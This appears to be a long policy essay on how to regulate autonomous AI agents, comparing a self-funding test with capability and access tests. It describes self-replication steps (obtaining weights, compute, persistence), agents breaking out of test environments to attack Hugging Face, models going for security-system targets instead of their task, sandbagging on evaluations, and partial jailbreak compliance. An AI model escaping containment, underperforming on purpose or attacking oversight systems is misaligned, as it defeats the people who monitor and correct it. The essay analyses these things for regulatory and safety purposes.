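NotPetya took over thousands of computers, so it would arguably have met the computing-power half of the resource test. The comparison with NotPetya therefore counts only against judging programs by their income.

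An agent that spread this way would also usually depend on a company's model, and the company could refuse its requests, an option defenders did not have against NotPetya. But some malware already gets around this by using AI tools installed on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes QUIETVAULT, which steals login tokens and then uses those AI tools to search for more secrets. Blocking the attacker's account would not stop it, because it uses the victim's account.

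### Whether the rule was ever meant for these cases

A supporter of the resource test could say that these cases have nothing to do with it, because spies, extortionists and hacktivists are people using a tool. Criminal law already forbids breaking into computers by any means, and international law covers what states do to one another. A rule on autonomous replication is for agents that nobody is running, where the police may have no suspect.

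Most serious crimes require intent, which a court can find in an extortionist but not in an agent without an owner, so a rule for ownerless agents would fill a gap in the law. Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are separate questions, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. A rule about independent agents would not address those break-ins, but it could still be useful for the agents it is meant to cover.

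An agent that fails to fund itself may still be dangerous, so it is a mistake to use the resource test to class every such agent as an ordinary tool. The reply therefore defends the test only as a rule for ownerless agents, not as a way to sort dangerous agents from safe ones. The original definition of ARA was not limited to ownerless agents either.

Existing law is also hard to use against some sponsors. International law doesn't clearly prohibit spying in peacetime. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Laws against hacking apply to the attacker and don't settle what the company selling the model should have done beforehand.

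Criminals' tools are also getting harder to distinguish from agents that nobody runs. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose tools kept collecting material and looking for security flaws while their owners were away. In November, Google described a system called exploit_agent, found on an exposed server. It compares a web application's code before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw, then writes and launches an attack without human approval. It was connected to several commercial models and some local ones. If police arrested the operator of such a system, it could keep attacking websites until somebody shut down the server, provided it had stolen API keys or a local model to run on.

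## The case for testing what an agent can do and reach

A system like exploit_agent is dangerous because it writes working attacks and can reach other people's websites. A capability test measures whether an agent can write such attacks, regardless of who funds it. Many people who favour such tests also ask about access, meaning the systems, accounts, tools and networks an agent can reach in a given deployment. For them, an agent's income matters only if it buys new abilities or gives the agent access it wouldn't otherwise have.

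### Life at the fringes

A reply to Segerie's 2024 post on replicating agents is still one of the clearest statements of this view. The critic argued that agents living on their own earnings would operate at the fringes of society, where people would constantly try to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, the agents would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The critic accepted that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, could do all this, but thought the threat overrated for models around or slightly above human level.

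In the earlier growth example, all the copies together would spend about $194,000 a day after three months without a takedown. That is less than half of what OpenAI says it is spending just to review its old agent tests.

The critic worried more about the millions of models that people would deploy on purpose at the same time, some of them for sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI. Such a model could do damage without earning money to run itself or hiding from the police, because the company using it would supply the servers and passwords. The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 fits this concern well, since the agents started from inside OpenAI's test environment.

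Others in the discussion doubted that independent agents would be so easy to suppress. One pointed out that people can buy or rent powerful graphics processors in many places with hardly any identity checks. An agent could pay intermediaries to get them and split its operation into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security. Police forces have rarely eliminated hacker networks completely, even with a lot of money and effort. But this person claimed only that such agents would be hard to shut down altogether, and expected them to control a small share of the world's processors. The two sides therefore disagree more about how long the agents would last than about how much damage they would do.

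They also disagree about what would happen if governments made the AI companies slow down. Independent agents might keep improving and catch up. The critic replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict a few scattered agents too. Another participant guessed that powerful agents at large would make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work. AI companies are much easier to find than scattered agents, but they can lobby against restrictions, so it isn't obvious which would be harder to control.

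The best recent evidence supports the critic. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. An escaped agent would need all three. Yet the same generation of agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. So agents in June 2026 were much better suited to working inside a company than to hiding from one. Their stealth may improve quickly, as their programming did.

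### A benchmark that people took for the danger

The critic also objected to how people had come to use ARA. In the critic's account, ARA began mainly as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Researchers chose it because it roughly tracked other dangers and was easier to measure. Later, people started to treat replication as the danger itself.

This history is only partly right. Kinniment and colleagues did propose ARA as something to measure and forecast, but they also worried directly about what millions of uncontrolled copies might do. The critic's point about the level of the test is more convincing. Others had defended ARA as a threshold that limits danger, because a model that can't rent a server and keep a program running on it is unlikely to manage anything worse. The critic agreed, but thought this was because the bar is so low. Most people could buy computing power,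 while the more plausible threats involve hacking at expert level or beyond. (Another participant thought that ARA would take a decent software engineer.)

A test with a low bar is useful for clearing weak models, but once most models pass, it can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. This is a problem for the resource test, which treats passing as the warning sign. On the critic's reading, ARA was informative mainly when a model failed.

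### What a wallet adds

Companies that sell cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because it can then earn, spend and survive on its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) lists this among the industry's misconceptions and distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. *Intelligence autonomy* is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.

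A language-model agent on a rented server has plenty of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, because whoever runs the server can switch it off. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, has the opposite combination because it follows fixed rules but is very hard to stop. Giving the agent a wallet changes neither, since the agent is no cleverer and the server's administrator can still switch it off. According to Allen and colleagues, the agent gains only automation, meaning it can pay and trade without a person approving each step. They add that conventional financial systems can offer this too.

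This is a good argument against treating a wallet, or a large balance in one, as a sign that an agent is dangerous. It is less effective against people who defend the resource test because they want to be able to stop agents. Anyone can open a cryptocurrency account without registration or identification, and Allen and colleagues accept that blockchain payments are harder to suppress. If an agent pays from such a wallet, one way of stopping it is lost, because no bank can freeze its account.

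The survey also lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems. But decentralised hosting would protect such an agent from being shut down no matter who paid its fees, as with the agents that outlive their owners.

### Testing for replication

To measure a capability, evaluators give an agent tasks and record how often it succeeds. RepliBench, a set of 20 such evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four areas:

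- obtaining the model's weights;
- obtaining computing power, including the money to pay for it;
- replicating, which means getting a copy running on that computing power;
- persisting, which means keeping access to the machine afterwards.

The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial companies make on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

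The separate scores are more useful here than the total because they show which skills came first. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to replicate onto a new machine and stay there. The skill closest to self-funding was therefore among the easier ones, and a warning based on it would have come while the agents were still poor at making themselves hard to remove. Supporters of the resource test could reasonably call this an early warning. But the tasks only check whether an agent can get money or computing power, not whether it would earn enough to cover its costs.

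An average over the four areas can also mislead, because a replicating agent has to complete the steps one after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent obtains computing power in 90 per cent of attempts, weights in 60 per cent, a running copy in 40 per cent and lasting access in 30 per cent. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.065$$

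The average score is 55 per cent, but the agent succeeds in only about 6.5 per cent of attempts. If it can try ten times without consequences for failing, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, but the chance stays at 6.5 per cent if somebody shuts it down after its first failure. An agent that consists of a few text files and calls a model over the internet doesn't need the weights, which raises its chance on a single attempt to about 11 per cent.

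AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that a real agent would also have to stay undetected throughout. In its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions and found no evidence that any had tried to replicate without being asked. Models have improved so much since then that the judgment about successful replication may well be out of date.

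### The Critical threshold

OpenAI uses a capability test that directly affects its products. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

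In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, because early results were so strong. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, reports that further testing convinced the company that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Experts set the model to work on a well-protected web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws in it and combined them so that opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

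Neither condition refers to money, so Astra would be Critical whether a hospital, a criminal gang or its own earnings paid for its computing. OpenAI's precautions don't depend on who pays either. They have to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks, and detect and contain the model if it takes unauthorised harmful actions. These two aims cover the spies and extortionists as well as the tests that got out of hand.

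The test is also more practical than an audit of accounts. A developer can classify a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with Astra, whereas an agent has no accounts to inspect until it has been running for a while. A single classification covers every agent that uses the model, but applying the resource test to iLands would mean inspecting the finances of more than 77,000 agents.

### Capable and harmless, weak and harmful

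The capability test also has counterexamples, because high capability is not sufficient for danger. A model that can break into almost anything might find flaws in its owner's software for years without harming anyone if it runs on a computer with no network connection and a supervisor reads every command before the computer executes it.

Astra is a less artificial example. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test its agents had been taking and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to find out whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. Astra would therefore rank as the more dangerous of the two on a capability test but the safer on a test of what the models tend to do. OpenAI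 modelled this test on an incident that had already happened, so the results are weak evidence about situations that nobody has thought to test.

A model's good tendencies also do little to stop a person who manages to talk it into an attack. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused more requests than Sol (91.5 per cent compared with 59 per cent) but still went along with about one in twelve.

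But a weak agent can be dangerous in large numbers. Suppose an agent's attempts at a particular fraud succeed one time in 10,000. An evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no successes, and would then probably call it harmless. A million copies making one attempt each would commit about 100 frauds.

Running more trials lowers the success rate an evaluator can rule out, but only slowly. If an agent fails all *n* independent trials, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a hundred failures in a row, the evaluator can rule out rates above about 3 per cent at that confidence, but an agent with a 3 per cent success rate would still succeed about 30,000 times in a million attempts. AISI generally ran each task ten times per model, and a model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of about 26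 per cent.

Weak agents may also be able to make enough copies of themselves without earning any money. In one experiment, researchers used small, freely available models from 2025 to run a computer worm. The worm installed a copy of the model on each captured machine that was powerful enough to run it. On other machines, the new copy of the worm used its parent's model. Some people expect much stronger models to find and fix the flaws such worms rely on before the worms spread widely. Others, including a security professional who regularly deals with hacked companies, think most organisations leave even simple flaws unfixed.

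### When scores stop being informative

A capability test can also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known flaws, so even a far better hacker could not score higher. OpenAI was also concerned that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the new test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

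The replacement solved the immediate problem, but a regulator can't compare scores on the old set with scores on the new one. If a law set the threshold at 80 per cent on a named benchmark, for example, someone would have to choose a new threshold every time the benchmark needed replacing.

Scores can also be too low. Agents depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. On a standard set of programming problems, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the same model with a minimal setup. A model that falls just short of a threshold may therefore pass it a few months later because someone else has written better scaffolding. AISI's more recent results suggest that the gap between the best scaffolding and a minimal setup may be narrowing.

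A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this convincingly when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, though a few times a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on models writing down their intention to underperform, so it could easily have missed one that didn't.

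METR has dealt with some of these problems by relying less on any one score. For its June report, it combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked AI companies how they use agents internally, which is partly a question about what those agents can access.

### Why access has to be part of the test

OpenAI defines what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The cybersecurity results it published came from a version available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, not from the version ordinary customers get. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes a company vice-president saying that the model can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Whether a customer's agent can do so depends on which version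 the customer has.

Access can also make a mediocre agent dangerous. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and the agent wrongly approves one in every thousand forged invoices. If it can only draft payments for an accountant to check, the accountant spends a little time rejecting the forgeries it approved. If it can send payments of up to $50,000 itself, and criminals submit 2,000 forged invoices, the company could lose $100,000. The agent has the same skills in both cases and would fail any test of hacking ability.

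A useful inspection would list the accounts and passwords an agent holds, the networks it can reach, and the actions it can take without approval. The list should include any wallet, since a wallet gives the agent access to money, wherever the money came from.

Access of this kind seems to be growing. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services and sorted them into five levels by how much they let an agent do. The share of new tools that let agents carry out transactions, not just read and analyse data, rose between December 2024 and July 2025. AISI counted only publicly listed tools and didn't check whether they worked as advertised.

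Describing an agent's access is not enough, however, because a capable agent can extend it. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the internet from test environments that the companies believed were closed. An inspector has to test whether an agent can get out, preferably with a model at least as capable as the one the environment is meant to hold. An environment that contains an invoice-processing agent today may not contain it after a model upgrade.

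Limiting access also works only while somebody controls the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off the monitoring, and the developer can't undo this. AISI, citing outside data from 2025, put the best freely available models four to eight months behind the best commercial ones. If that gap applies to hacking, and it may not, a freely available model could match Astra between January and May 2027. OpenAI's limits on Astra would then have given defenders those months to repair their systems.

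### Who does the judging

People who prefer the resource test can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the companies largely judge their own capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose or built many of the tests, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Few outsiders could repeat the work, since it takes unusual skill to judge whether a model's attack on a browser is new and how much help the model needed.

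The company did reach its conclusion about Astra even though it meant delaying parts of the model's development and release and warning customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. But a company that calls its model the first to reach the Critical level is also advertising how powerful the model is. A developer that would lose months of sales and gain nothing from the label might interpret the same evidence differently.

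Independent testing only partly solves the problem. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, but its public report describes trends without comparing particular models or developers, and AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. The public can therefore learn that models in general are getting better at replication, but not whether a particular company's product has passed a danger threshold.

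Payments, by contrast, leave invoices, bank statements and blockchain entries. Two clerks who add up the same statements should get the same total, and neither has to understand how language models work. This is an advantage for a court or a tax office. But the records show much less about what the money was for, even on a public blockchain. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". An entry can show that an agent paid for an hour on a server, but not whether it used the hour to design a logo or to search for a way into a hospital's network.

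## Ways to combine a resource test with a capability test

Resource tests and capability tests are natural to combine because payment records are easy to check but are weak evidence of danger, while a capability test examines danger directly but is hard for outsiders to repeat.

A regulator could act only when an agent meets both tests, or whenever it meets either one. A milder, tiered rule would set light requirements for agents that fund themselves, such as registration and a named person responsible for them. Agents capable of serious harm would face heavier requirements, such as outside testing, constant monitoring and limits on access. The regulator could also check whether people could stop the agent, including whether anyone would notice the harm in time.

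### Six cases

The first three cases in the table are harmless earners: a tip-earning agent such as Pip, an arbitrage bot, and the seedbox network, assuming its users pay enough to cover the rent. The next two are the developer-funded agents that broke into Hugging Face and a state-funded espionage agent. The last is a hypothetical agent that can break into well-protected networks, lives on its own earnings and has no owner. A good rule should act firmly on the last three and leave the first three entirely or almost entirely alone.

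| Case | Resource test only | Capability test only | Both | Either | Tiers | Tiers plus stoppability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-earning agent | Flags (wrong) | Clears | Clears | Flags (wrong) | Light duties | Light duties |
| Arbitrage bot | Flags (wrong) | Clears | Clears | Flags (wrong) | Light duties | Light duties |
| Seedbox network | Flags (wrong) | Clears | Clears | Flags (wrong) | Light duties | Light duties |
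| Developer-funded agents that break out | Clears (wrong) | Flags | Clears (wrong) | Flags | Heavy duties | Suspension until the developer can notice a break-out in time |
| State-funded espionage agent | Clears (wrong) | Flags | Clears (wrong) | Flags | Heavy duties | Ban |
| Capable agent with no owner | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags | Heavy duties | Ban |

The resource test misclassifies five of the six cases. It flags the harmless earners because they earn money, and it clears the agents that broke into other people's computers because somebody else paid for them. It classifies only the sixth case correctly, and nobody has yet seen that case.

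The seedbox network is the hardest case to classify. It shares freely licensed videos, but it also adds servers without anyone approving each one, and a person who took over its code repository would control them all. A regulator could reasonably want to know that it exists, which is a reason to impose a light duty but not to treat the network like a hacking agent.

The capability test classifies all six cases correctly, but only because the table is based on the assumption that the test works. The test also gives the last three cases the same label, although they need different remedies. OpenAI's agents needed a developer that noticed them sooner. Only the seller of the model could cut off the espionage agent, and several hosting companies might have to act together against the agent with no owner.

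A rule that covers only agents meeting both tests misses the developer-funded agents and the espionage agent, the two cases with real victims. It could still suit a narrow purpose. For example, a law that let the police seize a server at once, without a suspect, might well apply only to capable agents that nobody pays for. Covering agents that meet either test catches all the dangerous cases, but it subjects Pip to the same rules as an agent that can break into a bank.

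Tiers avoid this if the light duties really are light. For example, PawLogic could register all its agents in a single file. A fee for each agent would work badly, because an agent that earns $90 a year and costs $84 to run would fall below break-even after paying a $20 fee, and the rule that charged the fee would then stop applying to it.

The duty also has to fall on the companies that serve agents, because an ownerless agent is unlikely to register itself. If a hosting company asks who is responsible for a customer's agent and gets no reply, it has the information the regulator wanted. There is some reason to ask this about agents that earn money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* observes that people put agents on networks that nobody can shut down "for a mundane reason: to earn", but it gives no figures for how often agents that earn are also hard to stop.

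The last column adds the rule that a capable agent may not run unless it is stoppable. OpenAI could halt its agents and wanted to, but it didn't find out for more than a week, so it would have had to suspend the tests until its monitoring improved. A state could halt its espionage agent but wouldn't. A ban would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service, though it would require the company selling the model to close the accounts. It would achieve almost nothing against a state running a model it had downloaded.

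### An invented population

Six cases chosen for their variety can't show how often a rule would go wrong, so this example uses invented numbers for a country with 100,000 agents. Of these agents, 5,000 fund themselves, and 10 of those are capable of serious harm. The other 95,000 are subsidized, and 990 of those are capable of serious harm.

| Rule | Agents flagged | Capable agents caught | Capable agents missed | Harmless agents flagged |
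|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource test only | 5,000 | 10 | 990 | 4,990 |
| Capability test only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Either | 5,990 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,990 |
| Capability test that misses a fifth | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Either, with that weaker test | 5,792 | 802 | 198 | 4,990 |

The resource test does worse here than random selection. A random 5,000 agents would include about 50 capable ones, five times as many as the resource test finds, because a self-funding agent in this population is only a fifth as likely to be capable of serious harm as a subsidized one. The earlier defense of the test as a rough indicator used invented numbers with the opposite ratio. Nobody has counted real agents, so either ratio could be right. The known cases look more like this population, since the agents that earned a little were mostly harmless and sponsors paid for the ones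 that broke into systems.

Adding the resource test to a perfect capability test finds no more dangerous agents and flags 4,990 harmless ones. A more realistic capability test misses a fifth of the dangerous agents, finding 792 of the 990 subsidized ones and 8 of the 10 self-funding ones. Adding the resource test catches the other 2 self-funding agents but still misses the other 198 subsidized ones.

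People often require two tests to reduce false alarms, but in this population the second test raises the share of flagged agents that are harmless. Suppose the capability test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless agents, or 990 of them. Used alone, it flags 1,790 agents, of which about 45 per cent are capable of serious harm. If agents must also be self-funding, about 58 are flagged, and only 8 of those, or 14 per cent, are capable. The self-funding requirement removes about 940 of the harmless agents, but it also removes 792 of the 800 capable ones.

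### When the false alarms would be worth it

Whether to add the resource test depends on how many extra agents it flags for each extra capable agent it catches:

$$\frac{N - (1-m)D}{mD}$$

If there are *N* self-funding agents, *D* of them are capable of serious harm, and the capability test misses a share *m* of those *D*, then adding the resource test catches the *mD* dangerous agents that were missed. With *N* = 5,000, *D* = 10 and *m* = 0.2, it flags 4,992 more agents to catch 2 more dangerous ones, or 2,496 for each one caught.

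A worse capability test strengthens the case for the resource test, but not enough. If the capability test missed half of the capable self-funding agents, the resource test would add 999 flags for each extra capable agent it caught. If it missed all of them, the figure would still be 500. The result depends most on *D*, the number of self-funding agents capable of serious harm. If *D* were 500 out of 5,000, and the capability test again missed a fifth of them, the resource test would catch 100 more, with 46 extra flags for each. *D* could be that high if competition drove honest agents out of business and left mainly criminal ones, a possibility raised in the argument about competition.

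The cost of acting on each flag also matters. If each flag leads to a $20 registration, catching one more capable agent costs about $50,000 in this population. If it leads to a $5,000 inspection, the cost is about $12.5 million. Suppose one capable agent in a thousand went on to do $10 billion of damage, roughly the estimate for NotPetya. The expected damage from each capable agent would be $10 million, which is easily enough to justify registration but not quite enough to justify inspection.

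A missed agent might also multiply. In the earlier growth example, one self-funding copy became about 400 within two months if nobody took any down. The $12.5 million then comes to about $31,000 per copy, and inspection starts to look sensible. This is the best numerical case for the resource test, but it holds only if the agent can replicate, keep a surplus despite competition and avoid takedowns for two months.

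### Rules that are wrong in some cases

Any of these rules will be wrong about some agents, but having an expert judge each agent on its merits can be worse, for reasons the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991).

In his account, a rule is a generalization that officials apply even where it fails to fit. Each rule has a justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. The rule is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. As a rule about danger, the resource test is over-inclusive when it flags Pip and under-inclusive when it clears the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

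An official who applies a rule's justification directly can avoid such results. Schauer compares a police officer who tickets everyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one told only to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can let off a careful driver who speeds on an empty road. She will also misjudge some drivers, and her mistakes may be worse than those the rule produces. Schauer therefore judges the two approaches by how often each produces errors and how much harm those errors do.

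Suppose an expert judging the agents in the invented population one by one wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones and misses 30 per cent of the capable ones. Suppose also that each needless flag costs $1,000 and each missed agent does $1 million of damage on average. The expert's mistakes would then cost about $303 million. The resource test's mistakes would cost about $995 million, nearly all of it from the 990 subsidized agents it misses. The mistakes of the capability test that misses a fifth of the capable agents would cost $200 million.

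The capability test is therefore a good rule despite its 200 counterexamples, while the resource test is a bad one because it misclassifies 99 per cent of the dangerous agents. Schauer's defence of imperfect rules applies to the capability test but not to the resource test.

Self-funding is a poor sign of danger, but it can be a reasonable condition for requiring a named responsible person. If the rule is meant to make sure that somebody answers for every agent, missing a subsidized agent is usually no mistake, because it already has a sponsor. Flagging a harmless bot like Pip only adds a line to a register.

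Schauer also points out that rules distribute power. He argues that if an institution may set a rule aside whenever the rule's purpose seems to call for it, the rule is not really a rule for that institution. This applies to a developer that writes its own capability threshold and can waive it when a result looks unimportant. The threshold may be useful guidance, but it constrains the developer only if somebody else decides on the exceptions.

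Schauer thinks much of American law is a compromise between rigid rules and free judgment. Judges treat a legal rule as a presumption, which they follow unless they see a strong reason not to. They take only what he calls a "casual look" for such reasons, rather than starting a fresh inquiry each time. AI law already has a similar rule.

### Laws that already mix indicators

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments to the Act, and marks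 no change to it.

Because testing every model would be slow, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Running that many would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The amount of computation used in training, like a bank balance, is easier to check than a model's skill at hacking.

The computing threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can contest that presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a risky model that used less computation can still be covered. Article 51 also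 tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when the technology makes this necessary, for example because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the first three: the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used in training. The version the EU adopted in 2024 also lists the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, which comes close to a criterion on access. None of the criteria covers who pays for the model or whether it earns anything.

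A lawmaker could treat self-funding as the Act treats computation, by presuming that an agent that covers its own costs is unstoppable unless somebody shows otherwise. PawLogic could rebut the presumption by showing that it can switch Pip off, and an arbitrage trader could do the same for his script. The agent with no owner would have nobody to rebut the presumption, so it would still count as unstoppable. The regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate subsidized agents, because the presumption would not cover the espionage agent.

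California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a company's revenue as one of its conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have additional duties, including publishing a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, these risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

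This revenue is the developer's, and it serves a different purpose from income in the resource test. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can afford a safety team, so lawmakers can ask more of it. But the condition has a gap much like the one that subsidized agents expose, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as any and have only the lighter duties.

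The two laws also differ on whether they cover a model before its release. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition covers a model that is still inside the company. The European Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far it would apply to the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face. California's threshold for harm is high, however. NotPetya would have met it, but the reported harm from the Hugging Face break-in was far below it.

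### Proposals that leave money out

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on limits that no AI system should cross. One limit in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists presented the limits to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

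This is closer to a test of control than a test of resources. An agent living on its own earnings doesn't cross the line if a person approves and helps with every copy, while an agent with a rich backer crosses it by copying itself unaided. The word "assistance" makes the line hard to get round, because a gang could approve all future copies in advance but would still have to help make each one. Later that spring, ministers at an AI summit in Seoul used weaker wording. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* quotes their concern about replication "without explicit human approval or permission", a condition that a single blanket approval might satisfy.

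The Beijing line concerns what a system can do, whether or not it does it. AISI's results on replication tasks suggest that some models may already be close to crossing the line if it is read literally. The line also does not cover most of the harm in the table, because the agents at Hugging Face and the espionage agent did not need to copy themselves.

For those cases, IDAIS has a separate line against systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. This line would probably cover OpenAI's agents, but it is less clear whether it covers the espionage campaign against 30 organisations, since people approved the main steps. The scientists expected developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and wanted governments to register AI models above certain thresholds of computation or capability.

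In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre judges AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He is least worried about systems that are strong in at most one, such as a bot that bids in auctions, which acts by itself but can do nothing else. An arbitrage bot is much the same. He thinks systems strong in two need more care, and he wants to keep companies from building systems strong in all three without showing that they can control them.

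In the tiers Aguirre proposes elsewhere in the essay, a system strong in two properties would have to be registered before training, and a regulator would have to approve its safety case before release. A system strong in all three would need approval before training began. Pip, which runs on a general model and acts for long stretches by itself, might well have to be registered whether or not it earned money. OpenAI's agents would probably need approval before training, and he would prohibit them if they exceeded his caps on computation. An expert hacking model that could do nothing else would rank below them because it is narrow, although it might be just as dangerous to a hospital. Aguirre allows for this by suggesting extra scrutiny for especially risky narrow uses.

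He also suggests making the question of stoppability more exact by asking for the probability that something goes wrong with an autonomous system, and a reason to believe that number. In principle a mathematical proof could establish that people can always shut a program down, but he says this works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. A regulator could start with a drill, in which an inspector stages a harmless imitation of a break-out without warning the staff and times how long they take to notice it and stop every copy. The drill would test whether the owner would find out and could act, but not whether an owner who profits from the harm would want to.

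### Evasion

The owner of a self-funding agent could ask a friend to pay its bills of $24 a day and secretly repay him from the agent's earnings, so that the agent appears to have a sponsor. If a rule covers only agents that meet both tests, this arrangement frees even the most capable agent from every duty. Under tiers, or a rule that covers agents that meet either test, it doesn't help a capable agent, because the owner would have to cheat on the capability test as well. This is another reason not to require both.

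Lawmakers could discourage people from subsidizing an agent to avoid the resource test by holding whoever pays its bills responsible for what it does. A friend asked to pay would then have a good reason to refuse, but the rule would not deter a shell company with no assets or a passing stranger. Since anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a decentralised network with a small payment, the law would have to decide whether someone who sends it $5 becomes responsible for it.

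Qu and colleagues prefer to attach duties to the agent's own assets. A court could freeze or seize its money, and the agent might have to carry insurance or post a bond, a deposit that pays for any damage. People who materially enable the agent or benefit from it would also remain liable, because an owner could otherwise set up an agent to take the blame. The bond is the most practical part, since it remains after the owner disappears. Freezing assets is harder. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the network level, so a court would have to catch the money when it passed through an exchange or another company.

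Owners can also change the test result by how they divide income among copies. In a hypothetical case, ten copies of an agent cost $240 a day in total, or $24 each, and together earn $300 a day. If one copy receives all the income and pays the others' bills, an inspector who looks at each copy separately finds one self-funding agent and nine subsidized ones. If the rule applies only above a surplus of $10,000 a month, an agent making $50,000 a month can split into ten that make $5,000 each.

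The usual answer is to count the whole group. California's SB 53 counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning those that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. Similarly, Technology's Legal Edge explains that under the European guidelines, a smaller model made from a larger one still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one does. Copies of an agent that share a wallet are easy to group in this way.

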